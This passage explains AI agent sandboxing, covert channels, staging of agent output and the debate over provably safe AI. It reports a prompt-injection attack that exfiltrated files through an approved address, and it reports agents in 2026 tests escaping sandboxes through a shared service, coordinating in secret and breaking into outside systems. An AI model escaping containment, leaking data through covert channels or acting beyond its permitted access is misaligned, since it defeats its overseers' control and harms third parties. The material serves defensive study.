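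The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the start-up code, the hardware and about 600 lines of assembly code were correct. In 2013, Klein and others checked the compiled kernel against the C code, so the compiler no longer had to be trusted. Further proofs show that a program can't change or read data without a suitable capability. They don't cover information that leaks through timing. They also assume that devices such as network cards can't write to arbitrary memory, since these writes don't go through the kernel.

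Someone also has to hand out the capabilities correctly. If the spreadsheet script receives one for the payroll records, it can read them without violating anything the proof guarantees. The script needs Python and other software written for a full operating system, so engineers can run Linux in a virtual machine on top of seL4. Linux remains unverified, but seL4 confines the effects of its bugs, provided the proof covers the processor and configuration in use.

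Strands Box has a much larger trusted base, and AWS's Marc Brooker, quoted by Help Net Security, accepts that "more code means more opportunity for bugs". A sandbox that used only Seatbelt would have less code to trust, but it couldn't enforce a rule such as "no web requests after reading a customer file".

### The confinement problem

In 1973, the computer scientist Butler Lampson asked how to let an untrusted program process confidential data and be sure that it reveals none of it. Blocking files and messages isn't enough, because the program can leak data through anything it does that an outsider can observe.

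In one of his examples, the operating system prevents two programs from using the same file at once. The confined program opens and closes a file at agreed times. An outside program keeps trying to open it, and reads "in use" as 1 and "free" as 0. The confined program can also send information by varying how heavily it loads the computer, or how much computing time appears on the bill. A *covert channel* is a path that nobody intended for communication.

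As with messages hidden in a choice of program, the limit is log₂ N bits, where N is now the number of outcomes an outsider can distinguish. If a job may take up to 600 seconds and an outsider can see when it finishes to the nearest second, the finishing time can carry log₂ 600, or about 9.2 bits. If the sandbox releases results only at the end of each minute, ten outcomes remain and the limit falls to 3.3 bits. If it always waits the full ten minutes, the finishing time carries no information, but a one-minute job takes ten. Lampson proposed this kind of remedy, in which the user decides in advance what outsiders may observe and the system makes the program conform, even if that slows it down.

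Noise makes a channel slower but doesn't close it. Suppose other programs also affect the computer's load, so that an outsider misreads 40% of the signals. By a standard formula from information theory, each signal still carries

1 + 0.4·log₂ 0.4 + 0.6·log₂ 0.6 ≈ 0.029 bits

At 1,000 signals per second, that is 29 bits per second, enough to send a 128-bit encryption key in under five seconds.

Engineers rarely close every covert channel, because sharing processors, caches and disks keeps computing cheap. Instead, they usually try to limit how fast data can leak. In 1985, the US Department of Defense's criteria for secure computers treated channels below 1 bit per second as acceptable in most settings. At that rate, a one-gigabyte database would take more than 250 years to leak, but a 128-bit key would take about two minutes. A rate limit therefore protects large amounts of data but not small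 secrets, which are safer outside the sandbox.

Data can leak much faster through an approved internet address. Claude Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers, so its network filter allowed their address. Outside researchers reported that an attacker could hide instructions in a file and make Claude upload the user's other files to the attacker's own Anthropic account. The filter allowed the upload because it checked only the destination. Anthropic now also requires each request to carry a token that belongs to the virtual machine Cowork runs in. It concluded that approving an address grants access to everything the service there can do.

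### Getting the work out of the sandbox

The merged spreadsheet is useful only once it leaves the sandbox. A common method is to *stage* the changes:

1. The agent works on a copy of the files.
2. When it finishes, ordinary software lists every difference between the copy and the original.
3. A person or a checker accepts or rejects the differences.
4. The software applies the accepted changes and keeps the old versions, so that the user can restore them.

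Stacklok's *Your AI agent doesn’t deserve root access* describes a tool of this kind, in which the user reviews every change before it reaches the real folder. *Sandlock* captures writes and deletions as they happen and leaves the real files unchanged, so it doesn't have to copy everything at the start. If the agent reads a changed file, it gets the new version, and if it lists a folder, it sees the original contents with its own changes applied.

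Users can switch staging off by accident. According to Strands Agents' *Strands Shell Security Model*, the software's settings file gives the agent a copy of a folder by default, but the Python and Node.js versions give it the real folder unless the programmer specifies otherwise.

The result still needs a separate check before anyone relies on it. For the merged spreadsheet, ordinary software could confirm that the grand total equals the sum of the 2,000 original totals. This would catch a missing file, but it would not detect that the script had swapped two customers' sales.

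Sandboxed code can also cause damage through the files it writes. Many programming tools read settings files and run the commands in them outside the sandbox. An agent can add a command to such a file in W without violating writes(P) ⊆ W, and the command later runs without the sandbox's limits. NVIDIA therefore advises blocking writes to settings files wherever they are, even inside the working folder.

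Human review is weakest when people have to do it constantly. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention as they received more of them. When Anthropic added a sandbox in which most actions needed no approval, requests fell by 84%. Reviewing staged changes once at the end also reduces interruptions, but a long list of changes can be just as tiring to check.

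Restoring the old files doesn't reverse what other programs did with the new ones. If the payroll software used the merged spreadsheet to calculate bonuses, the company may already have paid them. Nobody can take back a sent email or a published secret. The system can hold outgoing emails until someone approves them, but it can't hold back a request whose answer the agent needs to continue. Even a web search reveals the search terms to the search company. These actions have to be approved or blocked before they take effect, as they are with a gate.

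### How agents got out in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could exploit software flaws. The models ran without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, in sandboxes that were supposed to have no internet access. They reached the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

OpenAI's technical report shows that several assumptions failed, including the assumption that code without a direct internet connection couldn't reach the internet. The sandboxes could install software packages from a shared internal service, and that service could reach the internet. If P can contact a service, net(P) = ∅ is false, and the remaining protection depends on which of P's requests the service carries out.

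OpenAI also relied on the service having no serious unknown bugs. On 5 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken control of the service. It took the service offline, blocked the known weakness and resumed the tests on 7 July. The sandbox still depended on the service, and from 8 July agents exploited a different unknown flaw in it.

Two agents also gained full control of the virtual machines beneath their sandboxes. One then tried to reach the internet directly. The network rules blocked that attempt, but the agent got around them by going through the shared service.

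The agents were also supposed to be isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated through the service, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. The investigators understood that the service wasn't designed to prevent its users from communicating, which is the problem Lampson described. Their counts are estimates. They spent six days at OpenAI and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

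Difficult tasks gave the agents a reason to keep looking for weaknesses. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test's 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved. These were 22% of the tasks but 93% of those the agents discussed with one another. A sandbox that withstands ordinary faulty code may therefore fail against agents that spend days searching for a way out.

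OpenAI now requires virtual machines for high-risk code, adds two separate layers of network isolation, and is isolating or replacing the shared services. Two layers help most when they fail independently. If each has a 1% chance of failing, the chance that both fail is then 0.01%, but it is at least 1% if both rely on the same service and that service has a 1% chance of failing.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own tests, where it found three incidents, the earliest in April, in which Claude models had gained access to real organizations' systems. *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the instructions told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but an outside company's test environment was misconfigured. *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (bne IntelliNews, 2026) adds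 that the error left the models with open internet access, so they didn't have to break out of anything. According to an Associated Press report published by PBS, the models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model.

Anthropic began the review on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. A failure this rare still becomes likely when a company runs this many tests.

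Before each run, ordinary software could check for this kind of error by trying to contact an outside server from inside the sandbox, and cancel the run if the server responds. That check would probably have caught Anthropic's open connection, but it would have missed OpenAI's problem because the direct connection there was blocked, as intended.

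## The dispute over guarantees for open-ended tasks

The methods described so far work on tasks that someone can specify precisely, such as speeding up a program, reading files in one folder or keeping a tank from overflowing. Some researchers want to extend them to AI systems that give medical advice, design DNA or run a power grid. The harm such a system can do depends on how people and the physical world respond to it.

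### Proof as the only path

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the strongest claim in *Provably safe systems*. They want artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, to be built so that it provably meets human-written requirements. They argue that this is the only way to guarantee that AGI stays safe and under control. In their view, an AGI's computations are dangerous only when they lead to harmful actions, so the system can remain a black box as long as it must supply a safety proof for each action it recommends.

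In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, says the proof should show that the laws of physics make the harm impossible, because even a superintelligent system can't break those laws. Such proofs may be far too long for people to read, but they need to understand only the checker, and Tegmark says a complete checker fits into 350 lines of Python. In a small demonstration he describes, a neural network learned to add binary numbers, and other software extracted its method as Python code. Tegmark and a colleague then used Dafny to prove that the code adds all numbers correctly, including numbers the network never saw in training.

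However, addition has an exact definition, so the demonstration leaves out the hardest part of an open-ended task, which is defining it. The claim about the only path also depends heavily on what "guarantees" means. If only a proof counts as a guarantee, the claim is true almost by definition, and the dispute is about whether anyone can write the proofs.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

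Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out what such a proof would need. Tegmark and Omohundro also contributed to this paper, which makes a softer claim. It presents the framework as one part of a portfolio and allows that other routes to a guarantee may exist. The framework has three parts:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world.
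- A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces evidence that the AI system, or a single output from it, meets the specification according to the world model.

A shield for a water tank already has a world model, a specification and a verifier, since engineers can write down how the water level changes. The framework requires the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, which is much harder when the AI system talks to people.

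The evidence doesn't have to be a formal proof. Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0 to 10:

| Level | What the verifier provides |
|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative evidence |
| 1–3 | Tests, which may be improvised, standardized or generated at random from a template |
| 4–5 | An automatic search for failures, at level 5 also using the AI system's internal states |
| 6–7 | A search that would cover every possible input if it ran forever |
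| 8 | A search that also shows how much it has not yet covered |
| 9 | A sound upper limit on the probability of failure, which is 0 if there is a formal proof |
| 10 | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

They consider levels 8 to 10 necessary for strong guarantees.

The scale for world models runs from 0 to 5. Level 1 is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, level 3 is a model that human experts have fully audited, and level 4 is a model with a proof that it follows from the laws of physics. Level 5 uses no world model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world. The verified gates for software agents come close to level 5, since their proofs assume nothing about what happens beyond the gate. Specifications have a separate scale that goes up to level 7, at which a specification would encode everything people want in every situation.

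A high grade on one scale can't make up for a low grade on another. A level 10 proof that uses a level 1 simulator shows only that the AI system is safe inside the simulator.

### Proofs about a model of the world

Critics mainly object that a proof is about symbols, not the physical world where harm happens. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The results covered bugs in the code, but not the physical landing or a defective transistor in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would lower the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

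Supporters agree that the guarantee is about a model, but reply that the model doesn't have to be exact as long as it doesn't understate the danger. For example, an engineer can assume that the road is always wet. The calculated stopping distance will usually be too long, but a proof that the car stops in time will also hold on dry roads. It won't hold on icy roads, so someone still has to anticipate conditions worse than the ones assumed.

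Nobody can predict people precisely, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a range of things a person might do, without probabilities, and making the verifier check the specification for all of them. They also allow for a model that is sometimes wrong. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in the real world for n steps with probability at least

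(1 − ε)ⁿ

With one step per second and an ε of one in a million, this is about 92% for a day but only 7.5% for 30 days. Dalrymple and colleagues propose approving an AI system for a limited time and then verifying it again. But if engineers use the same model for 30 daily proofs, the figure for the whole period is still 7.5%, because only new observations can correct the model.

The framework allows software to compare the model's predictions with what happens and to switch to a trustworthy backup system when the two diverge. This monitoring is useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantee holds only while the model is right. But monitoring helps only if the mismatch appears before the harm does. It is also unclear how anyone would establish ε for a model of how people or markets behave.

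*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a more fundamental doubt from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who suggests that a safety proof might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that current theories are accurate within known limits, and that the specification can require the AI system to stay within those limits. This seems a good answer, at least for AI systems like today's. Not knowing enough about how bodies and societies work is a much bigger obstacle than undiscovered physics.

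### DNA and the human body

Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an AI system that would screen DNA sequences before a machine makes them, verifying that the risk of harmful use stays below a set limit. Critics reply that predicting what a new virus does to a person would require simulating the whole body. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a bacterial cell with a deliberately minimal set of genes, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who developed a widely used software-testing tool, criticizes a related proposal, which he attributes to Tegmark and Omohundro, to require DNA machines to verify that the DNA they make is safe for humans. He says this would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

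A simulation also needs data about its starting point. In 2024, scientists at Google finished mapping a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole. The map took up 1.4 petabytes, so a map of the whole brain at the same level of detail would take up about 1.4 million petabytes.

Supporters reply that useful guarantees can avoid these questions. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest a machine that provably can't make certain known pathogens. A stricter machine would make only sequences that a biosafety board had approved. The proof would then be about comparing sequences with a list, which doesn't require simulating a body.

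A more ambitious rule would reject any sequence for a protein that might help a virus enter human cells. This requires a model of the cell's surface instead of the whole body, though even that is beyond current abilities. The rule would also block some useful gene therapies and wouldn't cover DNA that someone inserts into cells by gene editing.

The critics' objection does not apply to the approved list, because the proof does not rely on any claim about biology. The proof can show that a machine makes only listed sequences, but not that those sequences are harmless. The board has to judge whether they are, and also consider whether somebody could join several approved fragments into a dangerous sequence.

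### Does the difficulty only move?

Hatfield-Dodds argues that the framework hasn't solved the problem but has "just moved it around a bit", because someone now has to show that the world model matches the world. He would prefer researchers to study directly which harms are likely and what would prevent them.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world. A world model at least makes them explicit, so that regulators and the public can challenge them. Moving the difficulty can also reduce it. As they point out, the rules of chess are much simpler than a strategy for playing it well. Software can easily check that a chess program makes only legal moves, even if nobody understands why the program chose them.

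The move therefore helps only if the world model is easier to check than the AI system's behaviour. This is true for chess and for a list of approved DNA sequences, but probably not for medical advice, because the model would have to include the patient's body, circumstances and likely reaction. A doctor could review the advice itself more easily.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system that can carry out complicated and dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, so good enough world models must be possible. This argument is weaker. An attacker has to predict the results of only one plan, while a safety proof has to cover every way harm could occur. The attacker's predictions may also be stored in weights that nobody can interpret. And an AI system can do harm by accident because it predicts badly.

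Two of Hatfield-Dodds's other objections apply to particular versions of the idea. He says even a small language model has far too many weights for formal tools to handle. This is a problem for proofs about the model itself, but a verifier that checks each output doesn't need to analyze the weights. He also doubts that people can avoid the risks of general AI by using AI only to write verified tools. Ordinary software won't match machine learning at everything, and a simple loop can turn a tool into an agent by getting the best next action from it and sending that action to a robot. A gate in front of the robot would still limit that agent, but only if the robot's owner had installed one.

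### Two rules for an assistant

Suppose a user gives an AI assistant two rules, "no payment above 100 dollars a day" and "no advice that harms the user". Most of the words have a workable formal version:

| Words | Formal version | Possible gap between the rule and the intention |
|---|---|---|
| payment | A call to the `pay` tool | A free trial that later costs $90 a month |
| above 100 dollars a day | Payments from midnight to midnight total more than $100 | $100 at 23:59 and another $100 at 00:01 |
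| advice | Any message to the user | None that matters, though it covers more than advice |
| the user | The account holder | A relative who borrows the account |
| harms | None that works in general | People disagree about what counts |

The payment rule requires that, for every day,

the sum of all payments made that day ≤ 100

A gate that keeps a running total can enforce this rule whatever the assistant tries to do. The rule may still differ from what the user meant, but the user can check the cases in the table and correct it, for instance by totalling over any 24-hour period instead of a calendar day.

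For the other rule, Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British research programme, suggests a possible form. The specification can limit the probability of a harmful outcome by comparison with doing nothing. For a message m and a small allowance δ, that gives

P(harm if the assistant sends m) ≤ P(harm if it sends nothing) + δ

The formula is precise, but someone has to define "harm" and supply both probabilities. Suppose a user asks how much ibuprofen to take for back pain. The usual dose helps most adults but can injure someone with kidney disease, and the user may not know they have it. They may also misread the answer and take twice as much. Even with complete information, people might disagree about whether pain relief is worth a small risk of stomach bleeding.

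A cautious model doesn't solve this problem. If it allows for everything a person might do, almost any message could lead to harm, so the verifier will reject nearly all messages. If it allows only for sensible reactions, the guarantee doesn't protect users who react in other ways. The payment rule avoids this because the gate controls the payment itself, whereas it doesn't control what a user does after reading a message.

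Staying silent always satisfies the formula, because the formula then compares doing nothing with doing nothing. An assistant could therefore satisfy it while ignoring a user who describes the symptoms of a heart attack.

Dalrymple and colleagues themselves consider several ways around the problem of harmful advice. One is to require that the AI system never gives advice it believes to be harmful, but there is no reliable way to tell what a black-box system believes. Another is to use a proxy that software can check, such as "never state a dose above the limit on the label". The ibuprofen advice would pass that check and still injure someone with kidney disease. Proxies also become less reliable when an AI system optimizes for them. For example, the system might recommend permitted doses of three drugs that are dangerous in combination.

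A specification can also use a neural network trained on examples to define "harm". The proof then shows that the network classified the message as harmless, and people have to test the network to find out how often it is right.

### What Safeguarded AI had produced by late 2026

Safeguarded AI is a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, who co-led the work on the framework. It aimed to show that leading AI models could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through verified "gatekeepers".

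Both aims have changed. ARIA stopped its plan to develop specialized AI systems for the programme. Dalrymple explains in the agency's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million to software tools for modelling and proof. It later dropped a planned round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. Ammann, who has taken over as director, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

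According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, fast progress had also disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. None of these reasons is an admission that the critics were right about world models, but the change moves the programme towards software, where formal verification already has a track record. Ammann cites an earlier US military research programme in which verified components, including the seL4 kernel, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems such as a crewed helicopter.

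By autumn 2026, most of the results ARIA described were still intermediate. ARIA had funded 22 theory projects, which together are meant to define languages for world models, specifications and proofs. A team working on pharmaceutical supply chains had interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of the processes. Eight funded cybersecurity projects had aims ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. In November, ARIA was inviting more teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs, and a separate team would then attack that software. The agency's programme page reported neither a finished toolkit nor a working gatekeeper for an open-ended task. The programme runs until the end of 2027.

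Ammann also lists the problem, raised earlier by critics, of how an outsider can know that a proof applies to the system in front of them. A DNA machine might contain a defect or a back door that its proof doesn't cover, and the user of an online chatbot can't inspect its servers. Cryptographic signatures and tamper-resistant hardware could help, but users would then have to trust the hardware's maker.

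### When AI systems write the specifications and proofs

Critics agreed that AI would help with proofs but doubted that it would help soon enough with models and specifications. The successes so far fit that view. For example, Trivet's proofs about compiler rewrites and Djinnlang's verified programs both involve software with exact definitions. Dalrymple sees a further benefit in training AI systems with proof checkers, which are much harder to cheat than tests.

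As proofs become easier to produce, the specification matters more. As Ammann puts it, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people have to understand and audit. If an AI system writes those too, it can introduce mistakes that no proof will reveal, like the rule about an empty list in the PocketFlow test. Dalrymple and colleagues propose having AI systems rewrite old software after inferring its intended function from the code. If an old billing program mistakenly charges some customers twice, the inferred specification may require the double charge, and the proof will then confirm that the new program also charges them twice.

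AI systems can also help people review specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having them find cases where two candidate specifications differ. For the payment rule, an AI system could present the two $100 payments on either side of midnight, which a calendar-day limit allows and a 24-hour limit refuses. The user can choose between the two rules in seconds without reading a formula. Ordinary software can confirm that the rules differ on this case, so the user doesn't have to trust the AI system about that. But the AI system may leave out other important cases. A user who has seen the midnight case might approve the rule without thinking of free trials.

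An AI system could generate thousands of cases of possibly harmful advice like the one about ibuprofen, but people would have to judge each one, and doctors might disagree. Even then, the judgements wouldn't be enough to determine the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues note that when software tries to learn what people want from data, several different answers usually fit, and in many settings this is true even with unlimited data. Two definitions of harm could give the same answer for every reviewed case but different answers for the next user's question.
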